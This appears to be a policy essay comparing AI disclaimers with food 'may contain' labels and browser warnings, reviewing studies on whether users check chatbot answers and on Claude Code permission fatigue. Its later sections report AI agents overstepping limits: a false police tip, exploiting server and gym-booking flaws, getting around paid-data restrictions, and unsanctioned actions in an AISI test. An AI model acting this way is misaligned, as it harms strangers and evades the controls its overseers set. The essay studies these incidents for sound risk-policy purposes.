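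These results measure intentions, and the questions may have encouraged the answers. The message advised people to check authoritative sources and consult professionals, and the questionnaire then asked whether they intended to do so. The trial's only measure of behaviour was whether people opened a panel of source information after answering the questions, which takes much less effort than calling a pharmacist. With the additions, 42 percent opened it, compared with 27 percent without them, but this difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.07). The additions also said that source information was available to open, which may have prompted some of the clicks.

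The trial cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of the message because everyone saw both or neither. The labels were placeholders such as "authoritative source A", so nobody had to judge a real source. The message was the same for both answers, which makes it more like a general warning than a specific cue. Participants saw screenshots, whereas people in a real chat ask follow-up questions and may be in a hurry. None of the answers was false, so the trial does not show whether the labels and message would help anyone catch an error. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may merely have become less willing to trust accurate information.

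### Choosing an AI system from a shelf

People see all of these cues when they are already using a particular AI, whereas a shopper reads the packet before choosing. The closest AI counterpart is an experiment by Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*. Each of the 330 online participants made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or leave it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned a small bonus for each correct result.

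Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Some groups saw only the systems' names, while others saw an accuracy label for each system, with a score of about 65 or 90 percent. A low score always meant a bad system, but a third of the bad systems had a high score because the test did not reveal the poor quality of their training data.

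The table shows how often people who used an AI chose a bad one. The last column gives the rate for someone who picks at random among the high-scoring systems.

| Bad systems out of ten | Chose a bad one, no label | Chose a bad one, accuracy label | Random pick among high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75% |

The label led to about 1.2 more correct results in every ten decisions when three systems were bad, and about 0.8 more when six were. With nine bad systems, there was no significant gain, mainly because the label no longer separated good systems from bad ones. Three of the four systems with a high score were bad, so even someone who read the label perfectly would choose badly 75 percent of the time. Erlei and colleagues conclude instead that people used the label less effectively as bad systems became more common.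 They put the share of bad choices in the last group at 55 percentage points above the ideal, but measured against that 75 percent, the excess is closer to 10 points.

A high score in this market, like the absence of a PAL on a packet, is reassuring but not a guarantee. A low score differs from a PAL because it was never a false alarm, whereas most foods with a "may contain" label have no detectable allergen. The participants therefore had less reason to ignore a low score than allergic shoppers have to ignore a PAL.

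Another 30 people faced nine bad systems and one good one, but also saw the quality of each system's training data, so they could identify the good one with certainty. They chose a bad system in only 7.7 percent of the decisions they handed over. But they handed over just 57.7 percent of their decisions, even though the good system was right 90 percent of the time and people are typically right 50 to 60 percent of the time on such tasks. Through this reluctance, they lost the equivalent of about five correct results out of 30. The researchers suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust could explain it.

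Conditions in the experimental market were more favourable to labels than they would be in a real one. The scores were accurate and free, and sellers could not hide bad results or choose a flattering test. Participants learned after every decision whether it was correct, while someone who takes a chatbot's advice on medicines may never find out. Participants also had to accept an AI's decision without seeing it first, so the experiment did not test whether people check individual answers.

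### Time, lost advice and false reassurance

In the 2025 experiment, links without an explanation added about 11 seconds to the time people spent on a question when the AI was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong. People who opened a link spent about a minute longer than people who did not. It is worth spending a minute to avoid a dangerous combination of medicines, but someone who asks 20 routine questions a day would spend about 20 minutes opening links.

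Cues can also make people reject good advice. In the 2024 experiment, the same people saw hedged and unhedged answers. First-person hedges lowered people's accuracy from 92.2 to 89.2 percent when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6 to 52.0 percent when the AI was wrong. Impersonal hedges lowered accuracy from 94.8 to 83.1 percent when the AI was right and raised it from 32.8 to 48.0 percent when it was wrong. These figures, from an exploratory analysis, imply that first-person hedges placed at random improve overall accuracy only if more than about 26 percent of the AI's answers are wrong, compared with about 43 percent for impersonal hedges. To improve overall accuracy, the developer of a more accurate chatbot would have to target hedges at the doubtful answers.

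People who saw first-person hedges were also less inclined to use the system, at 2.91 on a 5-point scale compared with 3.25 for those who saw no hedge. The impersonal hedge did not have this effect. As with the gentler wordings on food, a company that wants to keep its customers therefore has a reason to prefer the impersonal hedge, even though the evidence that it helps is weaker.

If a chatbot hedges some answers, readers may assume that the rest are safe. One participant in the 2024 experiment wrote that when the AI "seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time". The averages show no clear sign of this effect. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the impersonal group were right 32.8 percent of the time, compared with 33.0 percent in the group that never saw a hedge. The first-person group did better than both. But each person answered only eight questions, and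 because the hedges were random, participants had no reason to learn that unhedged answers were safer.

If cues were usually right, people would have a reason to trust output that carried no warning. Cabrera and colleagues found that people relied more on the AI when they saw no description of a weakness. This helped because the researchers had described the categories where the AI was weak. If a developer missed one, the same habit would lead people to accept more errors there. Similarly, a chatbot that matched its wording to its confidence would state a falsehood firmly whenever the model was confident and wrong.

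Links can also reassure people. In the 2025 experiment, when the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised people's average confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although only 32 percent of those answers were correct.

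## Usage records on whether people check, and what repetition does to warnings

Most people in the experiments on AI warnings saw a notice or cue a few times in one sitting. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day could read the disclaimer under the chat box more than 3,600 times a year. That person also chooses what to ask and bears the consequences of a wrong answer, whereas a trial participant usually loses a small bonus at most. Repetition probably makes people pay less attention, but real consequences should make them more careful. A trial could therefore overstate or understate a warning's effect in daily use.

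### What people write back to a chatbot

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, matched 489,283 chatbot answers with the user's next message. The conversations came from a collection of publicly shared chats with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to let researchers collect.

An AI model classified each reply. Asking for evidence or confirmation, such as "What is your source?", counted as checking, disputing or correcting the answer counted as challenging, and carrying on counted as acceptance. The model excluded replies that did not respond to a checkable claim, which left 368,644. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7 percent of these.

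One person reviewed 200 replies that the model had labelled as checking and 200 it had labelled as challenging, and agreed with 89 percent of the checking labels and 92 percent of the challenging ones. Nobody measured how many such replies the model had missed, so the true share could be higher.

The table shows how replies differed with the features of the answer, adjusted for topic, model, answer length and several other factors. For example, the ratio of replies that checked the answer to replies that accepted it was 1.47 times as high when the answer had a disclaimer as when it didn't.

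| Feature of the answer | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a request | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Includes a disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Suggests verifying | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Mentions research, reports or experts | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |

These figures do not show that disclaimers made people check. A chatbot may add a disclaimer when a question is hard or sensitive, and users may doubt answers to such questions anyway. Someone who argues with a refusal may just want an answer. The table also covers only disclaimers within the answer, so the study does not test the line under the chat box.

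The features of an answer poorly predicted how users replied. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from these features scored 0.55. Predictions from the opening topic, the user's purpose and the stage of the conversation did slightly better, at 0.59. Scrutiny also varied widely. Among conversations with at least five relevant replies, users in the most sceptical tenth checked or challenged at least about 71 percent of answers.

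Biswas and Lin's 28.7 percent is not an estimate of how often people verify answers, because they had only chat logs, which leave out checks made elsewhere. A user who confirmed an answer with a pharmacist and then carried on chatting would count as accepting it, but one who came back to report an error would count as challenging it. A user who never wrote back would not appear in the data.

Users often had to ask the chatbots for a source or find one themselves. Nearly 32 percent of the answers appeared to refer to research, reports or experts, but only 1.3 percent contained a written web address. The first figure includes some false matches, and the collections may have lost links that users saw on screen.

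### Some people check everything and others nothing

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers outside the chat. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. Participants could open a Google search with one click or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

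Most people were consistent. Eighty-two consulted a source other than AI for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for some. Whether the chatbot was right had no measurable effect on whether people checked, which suggests that they could not tell from an answer that it needed checking. People were much more likely to consult other sources if they trusted chatbots less, and somewhat more likely if they thought a question was hard for the chatbot.

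The researchers measured trust after the experiment but treat it as something people brought to it. Someone who checked an answer and found it wrong might then have reported less trust, so part of the link between the two could be the effect of checking on trust. The search button and the browser extension may also have encouraged people to check more than they would at home.

People who checked more non-AI websites were no more accurate, but those who consulted other AI sources were more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions with confusing search results, so ordinary searches may work better for simpler facts. A friendly chatbot that used emojis led people to agree with more wrong answers than a neutral one did, without significantly changing how often they checked.

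If checking is largely a habit, a general warning can do little for people who already check everything. To be useful, it has to change the behaviour of those who check nothing, who also trust chatbots most.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people to study over-reliance as it happened. The participants ranked survival equipment, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen with a chatbot's help. The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers, including 11 in the article summary and 20 in the travel advice, and measured how far the errors affected people's final work.

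People who relied heavily on the chatbot to plan the trip typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who relied on it less copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. They also tended to read the task carefully before turning to the chatbot.

One group of nine paused before questioning the chatbot, but still accepted its false answer. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors, so asking "are you sure?" could only produce another argument for the same mistake. In the conversation study, that question would have counted as checking.

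These patterns are tentative. The software found 154 clusters of behaviour, of which Liu and colleagues kept 54, and only 18 of those were associated with clearly high or low over-reliance. They also told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits that made it hard to finish without it. A student who copies paragraphs under time pressure may behave differently when planning a real holiday.

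### False citations in court

Lawyers should be among the people most likely to check. Unlike the passenger in *Moffatt*, they have a professional duty to verify what they file, and courts have publicised the penalties for failing to do so. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and their opponents questioned these, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

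The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) had expected the publicity to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake, but the problem continued. In 2026 New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over a murder appeal in which ChatGPT had invented police testimony (The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*).

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The table combines counts of its entries from Willison, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), Blanchard and colleagues, and Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

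| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | – |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| 14 May 2026 | 1,434 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The total is still rising, but not noticeably faster than in early 2026. The rate also depends on how quickly Charlotin finds cases, so it is only a rough guide to how often they occur.

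Vaquill found that people representing themselves accounted for 885 of the 1,492 American entries, and lawyers for 587. The database records a professional sanction in 116 of the entries involving American lawyers, while others record only a warning or an order to explain.

Blanchard and colleagues take databases like this as a sign that awareness and general warnings may not be enough when checking is optional or burdensome. This is plausible, but the count does not establish it because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. American entries involving lawyers rose about 26-fold, from 14 in 2024 to 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. If the number of filings lawyers prepared with AI also rose 26-fold, the rate of entries per filing did not change, and if it rose 50-fold, the rate roughly halved. Judges and opposing lawyers have probably also become better at spotting invented cases,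 which would raise the count even if lawyers made no more mistakes.

The database also leaves out lawyers, possibly many, who checked and removed a false citation before filing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found errors in 17 to 33 percent of answers from legal research tools that retrieve real documents. At the lower rate, about 2,100 answers would contain 361 errors. American lawyers must have used AI far more often than that in 2026, so most errors were probably caught, too minor to matter in court, or never noticed.

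The cases show that some lawyers still don't check their citations, despite a duty to do so, the risk of punishment and years of publicity. To find out whether warnings reduce the problem, researchers could check every citation in a random sample of filings from before and after a court adopts a new rule. UNC Law Library describes one such rule, which requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist.

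### What browser warnings show about repetition

Habituation is when a person responds less to a warning as they see it repeatedly. Some of the best evidence from everyday use comes from web browsers, which record whether people turn back at a warning or click through it. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome had shown to users who shared their data.

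The browsers showed malware and phishing warnings when a site was on a list of sites that spread harmful software or steal passwords. They showed certificate warnings when they could not confirm a site's identity, which could be a sign of an attack but was often due to a badly configured website.

| Warning | Clicks needed to continue | How often people continued |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, malware and phishing | 1 | About a tenth |
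| Chrome, malware and phishing | 2 | Almost a quarter |
| Firefox, certificate | 3 | 33.0% |
| Chrome, certificate | 1 | 70.2% |

Most people therefore heeded three of these four types of warning. People were least likely to continue past Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, even though these took only one click to dismiss, so effort alone does not explain the differences. Accuracy may explain some of them. Malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, but people had less reason to heed certificate warnings because many were false alarms.

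Repetition probably explains part of the gap between the two certificate warnings. By default, Firefox remembered that a user had accepted a site's certificate, whereas Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose an office worker opens a trusted internal site with a faulty certificate once a day for 20 days, and turns back once when warned about a suspicious site. In Firefox, the worker sees two warnings and continues past one, or 50 percent. In Chrome, the worker sees 21 and continues past 20, or 95 percent. Chrome's rate could therefore be higher even if its users were just as careful.

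Repetition may also change how people respond to warnings. Akhawe and Felt found that people paid less attention to warnings that appeared more often, and CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue* reports their advice to limit the number of alerts. But someone who dismisses a frequent warning may have noticed it and learned that it is usually false. A new design might help people who have stopped noticing warnings, but people who expect false alarms need more accurate ones. Inattention, learned distrust or a change in who answered the surveys could explain the falling share of American shoppers who said they always heeded food labels.

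#### Laboratory studies and real risks

Earlier laboratory studies suggested that browser warnings were nearly useless, but they used older warnings, and the laboratory itself affected people's behaviour. In a 2006 experiment by Dhamija and others, 15 of 22 people quickly clicked through a certificate warning, and only one participant could later say what was in it. When Sotirakopoulos and others repeated one of these earlier studies, more than 40 percent of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to continue, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task.

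People were more careful when their own accounts were at risk. In an experiment by Schechter and others, participants saw a certificate warning while logging in to a bank's website, some with their own login details and others playing a role with fake ones. Overall, 53 percent continued past the warning, but only 36 percent of those using their own details did. Trials that test AI warnings on invented problems could similarly understate how much people heed a warning when their own money or health is at risk.

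#### Warnings that interrupt

A warning's design can strongly affect whether people heed it. Egelman and others sent 60 people fake shopping emails that linked to phishing sites. Firefox's phishing warnings all interrupted the user, and nobody who saw one gave away their details. Internet Explorer had one warning that interrupted the user and another that did not. Of the people who saw the interrupting warning, 45 percent fell for the attack, compared with 90 percent of those who saw the other. In a separate eye-tracking study, none of 16 people looked at the browser's padlock icon during normal browsing.

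The disclaimer under a chat box is more like the padlock than a full-page warning, because people can work for months without responding to it. A full-page warning before every answer would be harder to overlook, but most of the answers would be correct, so users would soon learn to click through it.

Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to make the safe choice stand out. In a field experiment, the share of people who heeded it rose by nearly 30 percentage points, although the new wording did not make the threat well understood. Good design can therefore change what people do without improving their understanding. This works best when the safe action is the same for everyone, such as leaving a dangerous site. It is harder to design a button for chatbot users, who have to decide whether and how to check an answer.

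Warning labels on ordinary products also change behaviour on average. The meta-analysis of 66 articles described earlier found a correlation of 0.39 between labels about using a product safely and people's behaviour. If half of a group saw such a label and half of the whole group behaved safely, that correlation would mean that about 70 percent of those who saw the label behaved safely, compared with 30 percent of those who did not. For labels meant to make people use less of a product, the correlation was 0.18, and the equivalent figures would be 59 percent and 41 percent. These averages do not show how a label's effect changes when a person sees it repeatedly.

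### When an AI agent asks for permission

A coding agent can interrupt people dozens of times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests.

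That figure alone does not show that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of requests, and someone who never read them would approve 100 percent. Users who reject 3 percent would be rejecting about 30 requests for every dangerous one they receive. They may be rejecting commands that are safe but unhelpful, and may still approve the dangerous one.

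The rate also covers only the requests that people still see. Anthropic reports that 25 percent of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and that 62 percent of users have at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands. People who still get requests may be more careful than average.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude submits for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely than single commands. That may be true, but people can also reject a plan because they want the program to work differently, and a single command gives them fewer reasons to object.

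To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

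Habituation could explain this fall, but so could tiredness. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the study compared different people at different stages. Those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when each tester would see the command.

The testers also risked little, because they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Programmers whose own files were at risk might have been more careful, as people were when they used their real bank details. Still, with more than 1,000 testers, the low overall rate was not due to a small sample.

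Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. The check became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. The company was making the case for its own product, and some of its other evidence is weaker. For example, among sessions that its safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so their work may have differed.

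The automated check still missed 11 percent of the planted commands, and Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People may pay more attention if they see only a few important requests, but the experiment did not test this.

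## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Food makers began printing "may contain" in the 1980s, when they lacked the data to say how dangerous cross-contact was, according to WHO's *In brief*, a brochure on precautionary allergen labels (PALs). AI companies' notices fill a similar gap, because a company can write "can make mistakes" without knowing how often its system errs or on which questions. The argument for using PALs as a precedent for AI has three premises:

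1. Some risk remains after the maker has applied its safeguards.
2. The maker knows more about that risk than the user does.
3. A user who sees a warning can avoid the harm.

If all three are true, a warning gives people useful information at little cost, and the maker ought to provide it. For the warning to be enough, most users must also act on it, and the harm must fall only on people who saw it. A company that cites its disclaimer as proof that its product is safe needs to show that these two further conditions hold.

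### Testing the premises

Some risk remains in both fields, since even careful factories leave traces of allergens and even good chatbots give false answers. But a banner warning that a chatbot may flatter users could excuse a fault that the developer can still reduce, much as a PAL could for a manufacturer that skips cleaning. To reduce flattery, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest having chatbots present several points of view, or ask questions that help users think a conflict through before siding with them.

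Food makers and AI companies usually know more than users about the average risk, but often no more about a particular packet or answer. A biscuit maker knows what else it makes on the same line, although many small firms have never measured how much allergen carries over. An AI company has test results that few users read, but it generally can't tell which individual answers are wrong.

Users also know things that the maker doesn't. A shopper knows how severe their allergy is, and a chatbot user knows whether they are asking about two medicines for a crime novel or because they plan to take both tonight. The FSA describes PALs as a way to help consumers assess the risk themselves, which is sensible when each side has part of the information. But to do that, people need to know roughly how likely the fault is. They can't learn this from "can make mistakes", and outside the Netherlands they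 rarely can from "may contain".

People can avoid harm by heeding a warning much more easily with food than with a chatbot, because a shopper can simply not buy the product, while a chatbot user still has to check the answer. But the shopper also needs an alternative that carries no warning. Allen and colleagues report that a survey of 1,355 supermarket products in Australia found precautionary statements on 65 percent of them. In the British count from 2001, 69 percent of the cereals in an average basket carried warnings about nut traces, although none listed nuts as an ingredient, so a person with a nut allergy who heeded every warning would have had few cereals to choose from.

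### What carries over from food

The incentive to warn too much is probably even stronger in AI. A food maker that prints a needless PAL loses some allergic customers to rivals whose packets have no warning. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have all carried a similar warning under the chat box, so users who dislike it can't avoid it by switching between them. The warning also costs almost nothing to display.

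The wording of AI disclaimers can also confuse people, but in a different way. Allen and colleagues cite a survey of more than 20,000 American products that found 25 different precautionary terms, and many shoppers wrongly think some terms indicate a higher risk than others. AI notices are more alike but vaguer. "Can make mistakes" applies to a system that is wrong once in ten answers and to one that is wrong once in 10,000. If one company instead wrote "may occasionally be inaccurate", users would probably infer a lower error rate, whether or not its system was more accurate.

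Warnings also lose meaning when they are everywhere. Codex's news page at FAO (2026) calls "may contain" warnings "ubiquitous", and shoppers have found nut warnings on packets of peanuts. Allen and colleagues argue that this has made the labels less credible and may lead people to take more risks. They add that allergic people who eat labelled food without a reaction can wrongly conclude that their allergy is mild and become less careful in general.

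Chatbot users can easily make the same mistake. If 1 percent of answers are wrong, there is about a 60 percent chance that 50 answers in a row will be right (0.99 to the 50th power). A user who has ignored the disclaimer 50 times without trouble may decide that it doesn't apply to the kind of question they ask. People don't notice every error, so even more users will get 50 answers in a row that seem right.

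A general warning on every chatbot answer is broader than food labelling has ever been. Even in the Australian supermarkets, about a third of products had no warning, so the label still distinguished some foods from others. A notice under every answer can usefully teach new users that chatbots make mistakes, but after that it gives them no information about the particular answer they are reading.

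### Where AI users are worse placed

The table compares the usual position of an allergic shopper with that of an AI user. The last column gives exceptions.

| Feature | Allergic shopper | AI user | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows they are at risk | Usually, from a diagnosis or a past reaction | Often not, because any answer could be wrong | People with an undiagnosed allergy |
| Knows the hazard | Yes, the label names the allergen | No, the notice covers any mistake | Screens that warn of a specific attack before an agent gets access |
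| Can avoid the hazard | Buys another food | Checks the answer or does without it | Foods that nearly always carry a PAL; answers that are easy to test |
| Is safe after heeding | Yes, from that packet | Only if the check finds the error and the user acts on it | Users who reject the answer outright |
| Can rely on past experience | Poorly, because lots vary | Poorly, because models and questions vary | Plain foods from a well-controlled line; a fixed model doing one narrow task |
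| Bears the harm | Usually, or their child does | Sometimes, but it can fall on strangers | Guests who never see the packet |

"May contain peanut" is for a small group of people who have a strong reason to look for it. An AI notice is shown to everyone, including people asking for a birthday rhyme, so most readers have no reason to care at the time. Shoppers with an undiagnosed allergy are in much the same position. The parents of a toddler who has never eaten peanut have no reason to check a packet for peanut warnings, so even an accurate label can't help the child.

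Some AI users, however, are better able than any shopper to check what they are given. A person who asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula can try it on a few rows where they already know the result. Someone who asks where a contract mentions late fees can turn to the page. A shopper can't test a biscuit at home, so in these cases "check important info" is more useful than "may contain". How well the comparison holds therefore depends on the task as well as the technology, and it is weakest where users need the AI because they can't judge the answer themselves.

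Knowing about a hazard also protects people less from flattery than from peanut. An allergic person who refuses a biscuit is safe from it, but research cited by Ibrahim and colleagues found that flattery between people still influenced those who recognised it as insincere. In their own trial, warning banners lowered trust in a flattering chatbot but did not reliably reduce its influence. They also suggest that a warning may give people a false sense that they understand how the system works, a feeling that other studies have linked to greater reliance on a system's advice. If that is right, some warnings could make flattery more effective, although the trial did not test this.

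Food products and AI systems both change after their makers have chosen a warning. Recipes, suppliers and production lines change, and Italian Food News advises suppliers to have procedures for updating allergen information whenever this happens. AI systems can change much more. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of a safety report by Anthropic, one test recorded a total failure rate of 25.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8 percent for the later Claude Mythos Preview. An accurate warning about the older model would overstate the newer one's failure rate on that test by a factor of about 30, while "can make mistakes" would be true of both.

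### People who never saw the warning

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website in Philadelphia. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. In the tip, the model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

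The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police department's response that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and investigators trying to find answers.

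Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this case and others. In some, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

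A disclaimer would not have helped the police, who were not using Claude and did not know that it had used their form. It probably would not have helped the user either, because the user was Anthropic. The company knew more about Claude's faults than any customer could and had written instructions to prevent harm, but it still did not foresee the problem with forms. "Can make mistakes" is also a poor description of this hazard, because Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop.

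These were automated runs, and a person watching the screen might have stopped the form before it went out. But harm to strangers also occurs in ordinary use. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) describes an Australian man who asked an agent running on Claude to book him into a popular morning class. The agent found a flaw in the gym's software, used it to book classes months earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another person from a waiting list, which he had not asked it to do. The man worked for an AI company, so he probably knew better than most people that agents can go wrong.

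A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, produced a more alarming figure. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21 percent), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This rate is a poor guide to everyday use, because AISI was testing the model's hacking ability with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off.

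Food can also harm people who never saw the packet, such as a child who eats a biscuit at a party, but the host can read the warning and pass it on. The gym member, however, had no contact with the man whose agent took their place. Someone who reads a warning and still lets an agent act freely accepts a risk on behalf of strangers, which is morally different from an adult ignoring a PAL for their own allergy. Those strangers can't avoid the harm by heeding a warning they never received, so the only protection is to control what the agent can do.

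### What a selective warning adds

For false answers, where the user at least has something to check, flagging the most doubtful answers is better than a general warning. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 1 percent of them are wrong. A notice on all 1,000 leaves the reader with the same 1 percent chance of error for each. If the developer can instead flag the 100 most doubtful answers, perhaps by using the model's own confidence, and these contain six of the ten errors, a flagged answer has a 6 percent chance of being wrong.

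| Group | Answers | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers, same notice | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Flagged | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| Not flagged | 900 | 4 | 0.44% |

A flagged answer is about 14 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one (6 ÷ 0.44). That would make the flag about as informative as the British labels for milk, which did well in laboratory tests, and much more informative than the American labels.

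The flag also saves effort. If each check takes a minute and always finds any error present, a user who checks every answer spends 1,000 minutes to find ten errors, or 100 minutes per error. A user who checks only flagged answers spends 100 minutes to find six, or about 17 minutes per error. Real checks often miss errors, which would raise both figures.

But 94 of the 100 flags are false alarms. American PALs have a similar record, and many shoppers have learned to discount them. Suppose that users who see only the general notice check one answer in five at random. They make 200 checks and find two errors on average. If flags lead them to check only flagged answers, they have to check at least a third of those to find as many. A user who checks 50 flagged answers finds three errors on average with a quarter of the checks, but one who tires of false alarms and checks only 20 finds about one,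 fewer than with the general notice alone.

The flag in this example also doesn't reflect how much each error matters. The four errors it misses could include the one about combining two medicines, while the six it catches could all be about football scores. A good rule for warnings would therefore be based on the harm an error could do as well as its likelihood.

### Control, assess, then warn

AI rules could follow the same order as the Codex guidelines, which is to control the risk, assess what remains, and warn only if that exceeds a threshold. A company whose chatbot answers questions about medicines would first try to prevent false answers, for example by using a verified database or referring difficult cases to a pharmacist. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act already puts design before warnings for high-risk systems.

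The FSA's approach to enforcement is also worth copying. A food business that prints a PAL must still manage allergens, and inspectors can act against it if it doesn't. Under a similar rule for AI, a company could not defend itself with a disclaimer unless it had also applied reasonable controls.

For agents, control matters most. Anthropic reports that it has built tools that, in its tests, blocked all the cases in its October report. It has also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is sure that its monitoring works. Its ability to take these steps after the incidents suggests that some of the risk was not residual at the time.

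The assessment would cover more than an average error rate. According to Italian Food News, a food maker has to consider how likely the allergen is to be present, at what concentration, how much the process varies, and how much of the food people eat at once. An AI company could ask how often answers of a certain kind are wrong, how serious the errors are, how much the error rate varies between model versions, and how often people act on such answers without checking.

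#### An action level for answers

A rule for AI could use the same form as a food's action level, which divides a reference dose by the portion size:

tolerable error rate = tolerable loss per answer ÷ loss if someone acts on a wrong answer

Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator tolerates an average loss of $0.10 per answer. If a wrong answer about a shop's opening hours costs someone a $5 bus fare, the tolerable error rate is 0.10 ÷ 5 = 2 percent. If a wrong answer about tax costs $500, the tolerable rate is 0.10 ÷ 500 = 0.02 percent. A chatbot that is wrong 1 percent of the time on both subjects would need a warning for tax but not for opening hours. Flagging only the doubtful tax answers would not be enough if the earlier figures applied, because the unflagged answers would still be wrong 0.44 percent of the time, 22 times the tolerable rate.

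The formula assumes that people act on every answer, and it requires a price for each kind of harm. Setting that price is manageable for a bus fare but much harder for a dangerous combination of medicines, or for a friendship that ended because a chatbot kept telling someone they were right.

Companies would probably resist omitting the warning below the threshold, since they would fear lawsuits over the remaining errors. The Dutch policy deals with this by treating an unfounded PAL as misleading, and an AI rule would need similar pressure. The rule would also have to make clear that an answer without a warning can still be wrong.

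#### Published rates that could serve as a starting point

AI companies already publish some rates that a regulator could use, mostly for agents. The table includes three that *Reckless Agentic Behavior* takes from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview.

| Event | Published rate | Problem with using it |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around a restriction, in Anthropic's monitoring | Under 0.01% of the model's responses | An agent can produce hundreds of responses a day |
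| Total failure in one test of reckless behaviour | 0.8% | Depends on the scenarios in the test |
| Destructive action in tests that began with text written for the model | 18–25% | The starting text may make the action more likely |
| Unsanctioned action affecting outsiders, in AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5 | 21% of runs | AISI ran it without the usual safeguards |

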